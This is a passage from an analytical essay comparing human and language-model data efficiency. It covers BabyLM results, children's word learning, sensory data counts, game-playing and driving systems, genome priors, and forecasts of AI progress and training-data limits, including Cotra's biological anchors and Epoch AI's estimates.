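Recordings made in children's homes support this range. In *Growing Up in a Digital World*, 84 two-year-olds heard an average of 17,267 adult words a day, with extremes of about 4,200 and 34,400. That is 130,000 to 1.05 million words a month, almost exactly Frank's limits. *The Natural Language Environment of 9-Month-Old Infants in Sweden* reports an average of 15,152 words in 12 hours, with one infant hearing 2,720 and another 37,599. At the two-year-olds' average rate, a person would hear about 126 million words in 20 years, so 200 million is a fair figure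 for an adult who also reads.

| 20-year-old | Words | Ratio of 20 trillion tokens to this |
|---|---|---|
| Hears little speech, doesn't read | 30 million | 670,000 |
| Typical speech and some reading | 200 million | 100,000 |
| Hears a lot of speech, reads constantly | 400 million | 50,000 |

(Converting the words to tokens would make each ratio about a fifth smaller.)

Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) also puts a person's total at about 200 million but calls the gap "close to a million fold". A gap that large would require a model trained on 200 trillion tokens. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion, one of the largest well-documented figures, which gives a ratio of 180,000. Closed models may use more.

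Even the figure of 100,000 times partly reflects developers' choices. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, only 7,000 times a person's total, and many later models use extra text to save on running costs. A model's training text also covers dozens of languages, programming, law and medicine, which is more than any person knows. On the other hand, Frank points out that even a child who has heard very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) lists three published ranges for the number of words children hear by age five, which together run from 6 to 60 million.

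### Language models with a child's supply of words

A fairer test gives a model no more words than a person gets. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits training data to 10 million or 100 million words. The larger amount is roughly what a 13-year-old has heard.

One standard test gives a model pairs of sentences, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table", and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compared several years of results from this research. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and guessing would score 50%.

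Rarer constructions are much harder for these models. To turn "The boy who is sleeping can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front, although "is" comes first in the sentence. Children learn to do this, but GPT-2 models did little better than chance on such questions, whether they trained on 10 million words or 50 million. Most models also trained on the same text three to ten times, while a child hears each sentence once.

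Bazin and colleagues conclude that these experiments haven't shown that a learner can pick up human grammar from as many words as a child encounters without some built-in knowledge of language. The experiments haven't shown that this is impossible, either. The competition's organisers, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), are more positive. They say the first round showed that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human amount of text, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning.

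Progress has been slow since GPT-BERT won in 2024. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that a diffusion model won on language tasks among models trained on 100 million words, with a score of 58.4. Versions of GPT-BERT that the organisers trained for comparison scored up to 63.0. Among models trained on 10 million words, the winner scored 58.3 and the best GPT-BERT 57.3. The organisers also began to limit repetition that year, capping training at a total of 100 million words, including repeats, in the 10-million-word contest and a billion in the 100-million-word contest.

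*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) says the 2026 BabyLM competition added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model from Qiushi Engine led the public leaderboard for 10 million words on 8 September, with an overall score of 42.25 against 41.80 for the best entry from another team. Qiushi Engine is an AI system at Zhejiang University that carried out the research itself.

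The leading models still fail at tasks that young children can do. Across the ten entries compared, scores ranged from 17% to 29% on tracking objects as they move between boxes, and from 36% to 41% on everyday physical common sense, where guessing would give 37.5%.

They also can't reliably learn a new task from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to replace fine-tuning with prompting in their tests, but found that the models had too little training data for it. They cite earlier work in which the circuits that support this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 12 to 25 times a person's total. Those circuits are only a first step towards useful learning from a prompt.

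How much more data models need than people varies widely by ability. A model can learn most of the common rules of grammar from about as many words as a person encounters, but it needs far more to acquire world knowledge and learn flexibly.

### Children learn faster as they go

Children get better at learning words as they grow, while language models apparently don't. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, tracked children's word learning through repeated vocabulary reports from the parents of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese.

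Frank assumed that the odds of a child saying a given word are proportional to *t*^κ, where *t* is the child's age. If every word the child heard counted equally, κ would be 1, and being 10% older would raise the odds by about 10%. The fitted values of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3, so being 10% older roughly tripled the odds.

Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words from recordings of children's conversations, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. On a comparable measure, the models' κ was around 1. Children's memory and processing speed improve as they mature, which could explain some of the difference. They also use the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones.

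The study shows a difference in the pattern of learning but can't determine its cause. It also relies on what children say, so some of the acceleration may come from their getting better at speaking. Still, it suggests that something other than how much children hear may explain part of the gap.

Training a model on easier material first doesn't seem to help much. Many BabyLM teams have ordered their text from easy to hard, usually with little benefit. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes one exception, a 2024 entry that had its model predict missing nouns and verbs before other kinds of words.

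### Counting sight and sound

Children also see, hear and touch the things that people talk about. Counting this experience as data can shrink or reverse the gap between children and AI systems, depending on the unit of measurement.

Samuel Knoche, who wrote the essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, estimated how much information reaches a child's brain through the eyes. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second. Because both eyes see mostly the same scene, Knoche counted the second eye as adding only 20%. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds by age 12, so the total is

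1,000,000 × 10 × 1.2 × 200,000,000 = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information per token, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 15 times less.

The middle row of the next table instead uses Villalobos and colleagues' rate of 30 tokens per image, with one image for each waking second up to age 18.

| What counts as data | Person | Model | Which has more |
|---|---|---|---|
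| Words | 200 million | 20 trillion tokens | Model, by 100,000 times |
| Images as tokens | 11 billion | 20 trillion tokens | Model, by 1,800 times |
| Signals from the eyes | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | Person, by 15 times |

The last row probably exaggerates what a child can learn from seeing. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern objects that most sensory input is predictable, as when someone sits in a room staring at a screen. Steven Byrnes adds that a fair count would also include the images that current models train on.

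**Blind and deaf people.** Byrnes estimates that sight provides more than 99% of the data reaching the brain. Yet people born blind are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that directly require sight. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

This is a strong objection to counting bits, since people can evidently lose most of them without losing general intelligence. It doesn't show that physical experience is useless, because blind children still learn about objects by touch and movement, which a model trained only on text can't do. Patel's point about deaf people is weaker because signing is also language. A deaf child whose parents sign may get as much language as a hearing child, and Patel gives no figures for either.

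### What a model learns from a child's camera

Researchers have tested directly what a model can learn from a child's experience. A boy named Sam sometimes wore a head-mounted camera between the ages of 6 and 25 months. A team at New York University trained a model on 61 hours of this video and a transcript of what people said, as Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* describes. If Sam was awake 12 hours a day, the video covers about 1% of what he saw in those months.

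Like CLIP, the model had separate networks for images and text, and it learned to match what Sam saw with what he heard at the same moment. When the researchers tested whether it could pick out an object, such as a ball, from four images, it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It also recognised many objects in pictures from other sources.

This suggests that a simple method can connect words to objects with very little data. But the model learned only tens of words, all names for physical things. It did very well on "sand" and "car" but no better than chance on "hand" and "room", which doesn't match the order in which children learn words. The psychologist Linda Smith told Scientific American that the work doesn't establish how children learn.

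Results with a larger set of recordings are mixed. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes language models trained on transcripts of videos from children between 6 and 36 months old. With more text, the models' grammar improved acceptably, but their grasp of meaning and world knowledge improved less than in models trained on machine-written text. The training data left out any information that was in the videos but not in the transcripts. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) notes that even the pooled recordings contain just 4.67 million words, far fewer than a child hears.

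Adding pictures hasn't yet helped in BabyLM either. In 2024 no team beat the organisers' baseline models for text and images. The only text-and-image entry in 2025 scored well below the baselines, though the organisers think the image data they supplied may have held entrants back. If seeing the world explains much of children's efficiency, current methods for small datasets don't capture that benefit.

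### Learning video games

Games make the comparison easier because a person and a program can play the same game for the same length of time. Some programs have needed far more play than people do. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years of recorded human games and 13,300 years of play against itself, while a person can become competitive in less than a year.

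But people know a lot before they start. In an experiment that Knoche describes, Dubey and colleagues (2018) took a simple game with platforms, ladders, keys and monsters, and removed the cues that players rely on. They replaced objects with plain blocks, covered the background with textures that hid which surfaces a player could stand on, and made similar things look different. They also made a version turned on its side.

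Each change slowed players down considerably. When the researchers hid the main visual cues about objects all at once, players took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. They explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves. Most of these changes hardly affected a reinforcement-learning program tested on a smaller version of the game, because it had started without prior knowledge such as what ladders are for.

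The tenfold slowdown probably understates the value of prior knowledge, because even in the hardest version people knew that objects don't vanish and that actions have effects. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how fast a person would learn with no prior knowledge.

EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system, shows how quickly a program can learn without that knowledge. It played 26 Atari games for about two hours each and learned a model of how each game responded to its actions. It used the model to predict the results of possible moves before choosing one, and it trained repeatedly on its earlier play.

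The system's median score across 26 games was 1.29, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score. It beat the human score in 15 of the games. In the arcade game *Asterix*, it scored about 62,000, compared with 8,500 for the human. But in *Private Eye*, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for the human.

A neural network can learn simple games with frequent rewards from about as much play as a person needs, which is good evidence that neural networks are not always slow learners. Most of the games where people still do better require planning far ahead, exploring large mazes or waiting for the right moment. Knoche thinks people's advantage in these games probably comes from already having some idea of what is worth exploring, which would fit the results of Dubey and colleagues.

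Byrnes objects to counting only the two hours. He argues that when a program practises thousands of times in its own simulation, that practice belongs in any comparison with a brain. A person replaying a memory isn't paying attention to anything new, so mental practice takes the place of fresh experience. He accepts that practising in simulation is valuable when data are scarce and computing power isn't. EfficientZero V2 is therefore better evidence about whether AI could cope with a data shortage than about whether it learns the way people do.

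### The teenage driver

Patel points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Knoche replies that this leaves out nearly two decades of seeing, moving and judging distances. Patel answers that even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count, Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

A 16-year-old has been awake for around 90,000 hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 14 billion supervised miles would take about 470 million hours, or 5,000 times as long, but nobody outside Tesla knows how much of that it uses for training. Waymo's scaling study used 447,000 hours of driving, only five times the teenager's waking life, though its models didn't have to find other road users in camera images.

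Knoche thinks the size of the car's computer explains much of the difference. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. A human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is very uncertain, the brain is about 4,700 times larger than the largest model that fits in the car's memory.

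Knoche estimates a 60% chance that about two years of varied driving would be enough for a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 to learn to drive as well as a person. That is far more driving practice than a teenager gets, but much less total experience than a teenager has had. The larger model would need more than 1,000 times the memory in Tesla's cars.

The small computer can't be the whole explanation, because researchers could test a larger model in a data centre, but nobody has yet shown one that meets Byrnes's challenge of learning to drive from a simulated childhood and 30 hours of lessons. Knoche thinks the missing methods mainly involve learning continuously from new experience.

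### Could evolution supply the missing data?

Evolution might have given people a head start equivalent to a model's pretraining. Patel argues that the human genome is too small for this. It has about 3 billion pairs of chemical letters, and each pair carries 2 bits because there are four possible letters. The whole genome therefore holds 750 megabytes, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Only 1% to 2% of the genome codes for proteins.

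The genome therefore can't contain anything like a trained model's parameters, but it could still contain a good starting point. In the mushroom example, each bit of correct prior knowledge saves about 14 labelled examples for a target error of 5%, and the genome has room for 6 billion bits. Frank notes that some researchers believe infants are born with basic concepts of objects, people and events. Some prey animals can walk within hours of birth, so a genome can evidently supply quite complicated skills.

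Evolution may also have found good rewards for learning. Curiosity, for example, wouldn't take much space to encode in the genome, and programs rewarded for novelty have done well at Atari games that need a lot of exploration. Patel accepts that evolution could have supplied the rewards and the settings of the learning process, while people learn the content during their lives.

Patel's better argument is about skills that no one evolved to have. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn a new programming language, yet AI companies hire hundreds of experts for each new skill, even for models already trained on most of the web. If prior knowledge fully explained why people need less data, pretrained models should learn new skills about as easily as educated people do.

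AI models can sometimes learn from as little data as people do. For example, a model can often use unfamiliar software after reading the manual once. But its parameters don't change, so it doesn't retain what it learned once the manual is no longer in the prompt. A person who learns the software still knows it a month later and builds on that knowledge. The fact that companies hire experts is weaker evidence that models need more data than people, since the companies may be paying for reliability.

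### Larger models or a different way of learning

The brain's size could explain part of its efficiency, since larger models need less text. But under the Chinchilla law, even an infinitely large model would cut the text needed by only a factor of 7 or 8.5. Multiplying that by the tenfold saving in the Slowrun contest would still leave models needing more than 1,000 times as many words as people, and this overstates the combined saving because Slowrun's models were already very large. Something else must explain the rest, perhaps experience beyond language, inherited knowledge or a better method of learning.

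In a 2026 essay, Gwern proposes that size would help much more if developers also changed the training. He would build a model with 10 to 100 trillion parameters and train it on only about 100 million words, chosen to be as varied as possible. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, would repeatedly rise to a very high level and fall again.

Gwern suggests that large adjustments could move a huge model from memorised solutions to general ones. The idea comes partly from an effect called grokking. A small network trained on an arithmetic problem may first memorise the answers and fail on new examples, but sometimes it learns the general rule if training continues for long enough.

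People's poor memory might then be a sign of good learning. Language models can recite pages of text, while most people forget nearly everything they read. Gwern mentions Kim Peek, who memorised books from early childhood but couldn't explain many common proverbs. Such cases are suggestive, but people with unusual brains may differ in many other ways.

The proposal wouldn't necessarily take more computing than current models do. One pass over 100 million words with 100 trillion parameters would take about 7.5 × 10²² operations, so 480 passes would take about as much computing as training Llama 3.1. However, the passes have to happen one after another, which could take a long time. Gwern calls the idea speculative and suggests testing it first on hard arithmetic, to see whether errors fall along a steeper curve. In experiments with repeated text, very large models with strong regularisation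 learned more from a fixed dataset, which supports part of the idea, but they didn't come close to human efficiency.

Byrnes expects a bigger change. He thinks the brain uses a learning method nobody has discovered, and guesses that human-level AI could run on a single gaming graphics card, even during training. He says this guess depends mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain performs, and only partly on how little data people need. He also doubts the brain is like an enormous language model, because the brain learns continuously, plans ahead, and has different wiring.

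Knoche agrees that planning with a learned model of the world is an important missing piece, but expects it to need more computing. EfficientZero V2, ensembles and rewritten text all save data by using more computation on each example. These examples fit Knoche's view, though they don't rule out Byrnes's undiscovered method.

Knoche and Gwern both doubt that people need less data because the brain has a better way of adjusting its connections. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that real brain cells could follow, but on computers these do no better than the standard method. A better rule for small adjustments is therefore an unlikely explanation. The brain could still organise learning differently, for example in how it stores new knowledge or decides what to practise.

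On the evidence so far, Knoche is right that many of the most striking comparisons are unfair, especially in games. But BabyLM compares people with models that have seen a similar number of words, and a clear gap remains in world knowledge and learning new tasks. Patel and Byrnes are probably right that just making current models larger won't close it.

### One training run for billions of uses

AI may be able to do much of the work people do without learning as efficiently as they do. Patel argues that a model can train on every public program on GitHub, which no person could finish reading, and that companies can then spread the cost over billions of sessions. If teaching a model a skill takes 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each, the data cost $10 million, or one cent per use over a billion uses.

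Knoche similarly thinks that models could automate many jobs even if they still needed 100 times as much data as people. In his view, people would keep an advantage only in work that changes faster than developers can retrain a model, and where automation would cost more than the wages it saves.

Much skilled work involves unfamiliar problems that developers can't prepare a model for. Patel counts software engineering as this kind of work, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. The cost of data also matters more for rare skills. If only 50 companies need a particular skill, the same $10 million comes to $200,000 per company, and a person who can learn the skill in a few weeks may be cheaper.

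## Forecasts and expert opinion, checked against the record

If AI systems learn slowly, the date of general AI depends partly on how much experience developers can give them. The best-known forecast of the early 2020s was a calculation based on this idea. Its date now looks about twenty years too late, though its assumptions about data weren't the main reason. Later forecasters and expert panels worried more about running out of text, but AI has improved faster since 2024 than it did before.

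### Horizon length

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used the brain, the genome and evolution as guides to the computing this might take. For most of her scenarios, the formula was

training compute = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

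F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, P is its number of parameters, and 1,700 × P^0.8 is the number of training examples. H is the horizon length, the seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts words gets feedback almost at once, but one that runs a company might not get it for years.

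Cotra's example is a model that learns to pick up new video games as quickly as a person. She assumed about 3 billion parameters, 10¹¹ operations per second and a horizon of one hour, because people need hours to get good at a game. The formula gives 65 billion examples and about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which she priced at $200 million. If one second of play were enough to judge the model, training would cost about $60,000.

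For transformative AI she assumed around 300 trillion parameters and considered three ranges of horizon:

| Typical horizon | Median training compute | Compared with Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 280,000 times |
| 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 800 million times |
| 1 year | 10³⁸ | 3 trillion times |

Even with a horizon of one second, the formula implies 650 trillion seconds of experience, or about 20 million years. At four words a second, that is around 3 quadrillion tokens, ten times the usable text that Villalobos and colleagues estimate exists. But the formula sets no limit on the supply of data, so needing more data only increases the computing required. That makes sense if the model learns in simulations. In one of Cotra's scenarios, many copies of a model competed and cooperated in simulated worlds for years at a time.

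Her main argument for long horizons was that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. The standard training procedure is far less efficient, and she doubted that researchers could design a much better one by hand. Training itself might have to produce a good way of learning, as evolution did. In evolution, each test of whether one animal learned better than another took about a generation, so each training example might last months or years.

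Cotra also gave reasons why the horizon could be short. People can reward a good step immediately, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth long before the benefit appears. A model could learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Long-term lessons might also be simple enough to need few examples.

The average horizon is very sensitive to the mix of examples. Suppose that a share *q* of them last one second, the same share of the rest last ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. Lowering *q* from 80% to 20% raises the average from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, a factor of about 150,000.

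In practice, developers have done most of the training with short horizons. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, and reinforcement learning then adds longer tasks with a reward at the end. Models trained this way can already do work that takes people hours, so short-horizon training seems to carry over to longer tasks better than Cotra feared. But they may still lack the ability to learn from experience, which was her main worry. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI gets better with practice, and reported that AI struggles to do so.

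### Why the date was wrong

Cotra gave the short horizon a weight of 15%, the medium horizon 30% and the long horizon 20%, and divided the rest among other scenarios. According to a summary by Epoch AI, this produced about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a median date of 2052.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, traces the error mainly to algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. Cotra's main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She assumed progress towards general AI would be slower, and said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

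Her assumption came to about 30% a year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%. With growth in computing included, the forecast implied that "effective compute" would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. Over five years, the forecast rate compounds to a factor of about 600, and the actual rate to about 140,000.

Growth this fast makes the horizon less important than the table suggests. The long-horizon median is ten million times the short-horizon one. Effective compute would grow by that factor in almost 13 years at 3.6 times a year, or in about 7 years at 10.7 times a year. An error that large in the data requirement would therefore move the date by about 7 to 13 years, provided that growth continued and developers could generate the data.

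Cotra had moved her own median to about 2040 by 2022. Astral Codex Ten also describes two later revisions. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's newer figures into Davidson's model and got 2030.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out the weakness earlier, arguing that the model was overconfident because it treated uncertain growth rates as fixed numbers. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) in a forecasting tournament also disagreed substantially with Cotra about hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency. The tournament had no question about how much training a transformative model would need, so it didn't test her data formula.

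### Four limits on training by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. The researchers estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow:

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power, spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
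| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits training because a model has to finish one batch of text before it starts the next, and signals take time to travel between chips. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030. Power would most likely run short first, followed by chips. Data was the most uncertain of the four limits.

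If methods improve threefold every year from 2020 to 2030, Cotra's short-horizon requirement falls from 10³¹ operations to about 1.7 × 10²⁶, well below Epoch's limit. The medium-horizon requirement falls to about 5 × 10²⁹, slightly above the limit, and the long-horizon requirement remains thousands of times too large.

To illustrate the top of the data range, the researchers started with a high estimate of the text on the web, 2 quadrillion tokens, and added 4 quadrillion that images and video might supply. If the total doubles by 2030, developers keep the best 20%, and models train on that portion ten times, the result is about 20 quadrillion tokens. This treats all ten passes as equally valuable. Ten passes are worth about 7.8 passes over new text under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text, so the figure is somewhat too high even if the other assumptions hold.

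Text alone would allow only much smaller training runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens is enough for a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ operations, while a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need around 800 trillion. The researchers expected images and video to add about 400 trillion tokens.

A shortage of this size might do little harm, because a developer could compensate with a larger model. With 300 trillion tokens, the same 2 × 10²⁹ operations would train a model with 111 trillion parameters instead of 41 trillion. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, the part of the loss above the floor would be only about 4% higher, the same as if the developer had a fifth less computing power. This estimate extrapolates to models thousands of times larger than DeepMind's, so it is only rough. The increase in loss would also grow if compute kept rising and the supply of text didn't.

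AI-generated data could raise the limit further, but Epoch AI left it out of its estimates. It speculated that using this data might double the compute needed for training. In Epoch AI's earlier work, making a model reason step by step took ten times as much compute per answer and improved the answers about as much as training with ten times the compute. A model might therefore write text good enough to train a successor that uses ten times as much training compute.

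Epoch AI's September 2025 update, *AI in 2030*, was more confident that data would not stop growth. Epoch expected human-written text to become scarce, but thought that machine-made data, images and video should make up for the shortage. It cited reasoning training, in which a model uses computing power to produce much of its own data. It also estimated that datasets for general AI had recently grown by a factor of 2.7 a year. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, which is a reason for some caution, though the report's view of data is close to the one Epoch reached independently in 2024.

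The essay *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic because it predicts that natural text will run out at around the time growth in training compute becomes three or four times slower, between 2027 and 2029. If reasoning training mostly brings out abilities a model already has, progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT could then take 20 to 25 years.

Some of Epoch AI's figures fit the first half of this argument. It estimated that the total capacity of leading AI chips was growing 2.3 times a year, while compute for the largest training runs was growing 4 to 5 times. A single run used about 2.5% of that capacity, so at those rates one run would need all of it in five or six years. Growth in the largest runs would have to slow before then. The second half depends on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities, and the evidence on that is mixed.

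### What experts have said

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known warning in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He said "we've achieved peak data", compared data to fossil fuel, and predicted that pretraining as researchers knew it would end. He did not predict that AI would stop improving, and he named agents, machine-generated data and using more computing power when a model answers as possible next steps.

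Other researchers disagreed at the time about what a data shortage would mean. Nature reported that Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta, told an AI meeting in 2024 that training on language alone would never produce human-level AI. Andy Zou, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested that models might no longer need more data. He said they already had more basic knowledge than any single person and mostly needed to sit and think.

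In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey that many people cite as evidence that AI is reaching its limits. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence. The question didn't mention data, so someone who thinks AI needs better planning or memory would give the same answer as someone who thinks text is running out. The answer also depends on whether "current approaches" includes reinforcement learning, which was changing quickly at the time.

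The International AI Safety Report 2026 emphasises the growing gains from techniques applied after pretraining. Stanford University's AI100 project, which assesses the state of AI every five years, reached a gloomier conclusion on 10 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the project's panel of 12 experts credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years. The panel thought scaling was now running short of new, high-quality data, and that the computing for leading models cost too much. It expected better algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning to drive the next phase.

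A panel like this shows what 12 well-informed people could agree on, not how common a view is among researchers. Its judgement that new text is scarce is plausible. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that machine-made data still isn't replacing real data in pretraining, though better data quality and post-training look promising. The claim that scaling as a whole is near its limit is harder to accept, because scaling also includes the compute used for reinforcement learning and reasoning.

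### The capability record

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. Its units are arbitrary. According to Globaia, which publishes charts of the index, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

According to Epoch AI, the best score among models without reasoning training rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* divided the record at April 2024 instead and also found that the pace increased, from about 8 points a year to 15.

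In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174. Extrapolating the trend up to June gave about 168 for that date, with a 90% range that reached 174, so the score came roughly five months earlier than the trend implied. The best score has risen by 37 points since September 2024, nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

This rules out that a lack of data had already stopped AI progress by 2026. It doesn't show that developers have plenty of pretraining text, because they changed how they improve their models. An unusually clear example is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which started from the same pretrained parameters as the company's V3 model and then had extensive reinforcement learning. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later. At the earlier pace, that 6.6-point gain would have taken more than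 a year, and DeepSeek achieved it without a new pretraining run.

Larger pretraining runs were also still helping. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, slightly above the trend for models without reasoning training. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released two months earlier, scored 142.7. Those results gave developers a good reason to spend more on reinforcement learning, whether or not text was scarce.

The index can't show whether AI would have improved faster with more text. It may also overstate progress in general ability, because benchmarks mostly consist of tasks that someone can grade, and reinforcement learning works best on those tasks. A shortage of good data on nursing or negotiation could last for years without slowing the index's rise much.

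### Dividing the credit

Researchers often divide past progress between computing power and better methods. In the figures that Astral Codex Ten takes from Crox, computing power grew by a factor of 3.6 a year and better methods made each operation 3.0 times as useful, for a combined yearly gain of about 10.7 times. On a logarithmic scale, computing power accounts for 54% of that gain and methods for 46%. Nature cites a 2024 study that found a similar rate for methods, with the computing needed for a given performance halving about every eight months.

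Neither calculation has a separate entry for data. If a developer filters out bad pages and reaches the same performance with half the compute, the saving counts as an improvement in method. Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress must therefore come from better data, but these figures can't show how much.

There may be no fair way to divide the credit, because the causes strengthen each other's effects. Suppose a new dataset alone halves the compute needed, a new training method alone also halves it, and the two together cut it to a sixth. If the dataset came first, it appears to bring a twofold saving and the method a threefold one. If the method came first, the credit is reversed.

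Reinforcement learning is even harder to classify. Patel sees it as a way of making data. Epoch AI says it uses compute to generate data, and treats this as evidence that compute drives progress. Others would call the invention of the training method an algorithmic advance. All three descriptions are reasonable, so much of the argument about what drives AI progress is about terminology.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel also treats open models' four-month lag behind leading ones as evidence that data matter most. Competitors can train on a leading model's answers, but they can't see its architecture or training settings. Patel argues that catching up should take longer if those secrets drove most of the progress.

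The lag is clear in Epoch AI's data. Kimi K3, an open model released in July 2026, scored 157.3, a level that closed models had passed in early March. But the lag has other possible causes. Open developers publish many of their methods, researchers change jobs, and different teams often have the same idea. The leading model's answers also reflect its developer's better algorithms. A competitor can copy the resulting ability without having those algorithms, so the ease of copying it doesn't show that the leading model got it from data.

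Researchers could test this directly by training four models with the same compute, one for each combination of a 2020 or 2026 training method with a 2020 or 2026 dataset. Comparing the models would show the effect of changing the method, the data, or both. The test would be affordable at small scale, but it could miss improvements that appear only in large models.

### Could AI research make AI more data-efficient?

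According to Patel, the leading companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the problem of slow learning. He leaves open whether systems that learn inefficiently could find a better way to learn.

An AI system that learns inefficiently could in principle still discover a more efficient method, just as a slow runner can design a fast car. Research on data efficiency is also unusually well suited to automation, because the experiments are small and produce a clear score. Training a model with 300 million parameters for eight passes over 200 million tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The compute used to train Llama 3.1 would be enough for 12 million such runs.

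Some early signs are encouraging. The AI system Qiushi Engine topped a BabyLM leaderboard with its own research, though only narrowly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling about every month. But that measures how much work they give to AI, which could include a lot of routine programming unrelated to data efficiency.

Progress in data efficiency could also be slow. Cotra pointed out in 2020 that the standard training procedure had been used for decades without becoming dramatically more data-efficient. Five- to tenfold data savings on small datasets since 2025 weaken that argument but still fall far short of human efficiency. Epoch AI notes some evidence that researchers need growing amounts of compute to discover better algorithms. If so, a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would make much less than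 a million times the progress.

If models still need 1,000 times as many words as people, even after known ways of saving data are counted, and data efficiency doubles every year, closing the gap would take ten years. If AI tripled the pace of research, it would take a little over three. However, a method that works on 200 million tokens may fail on 15 trillion, and automated researchers would need the same large training runs as human researchers to find out.
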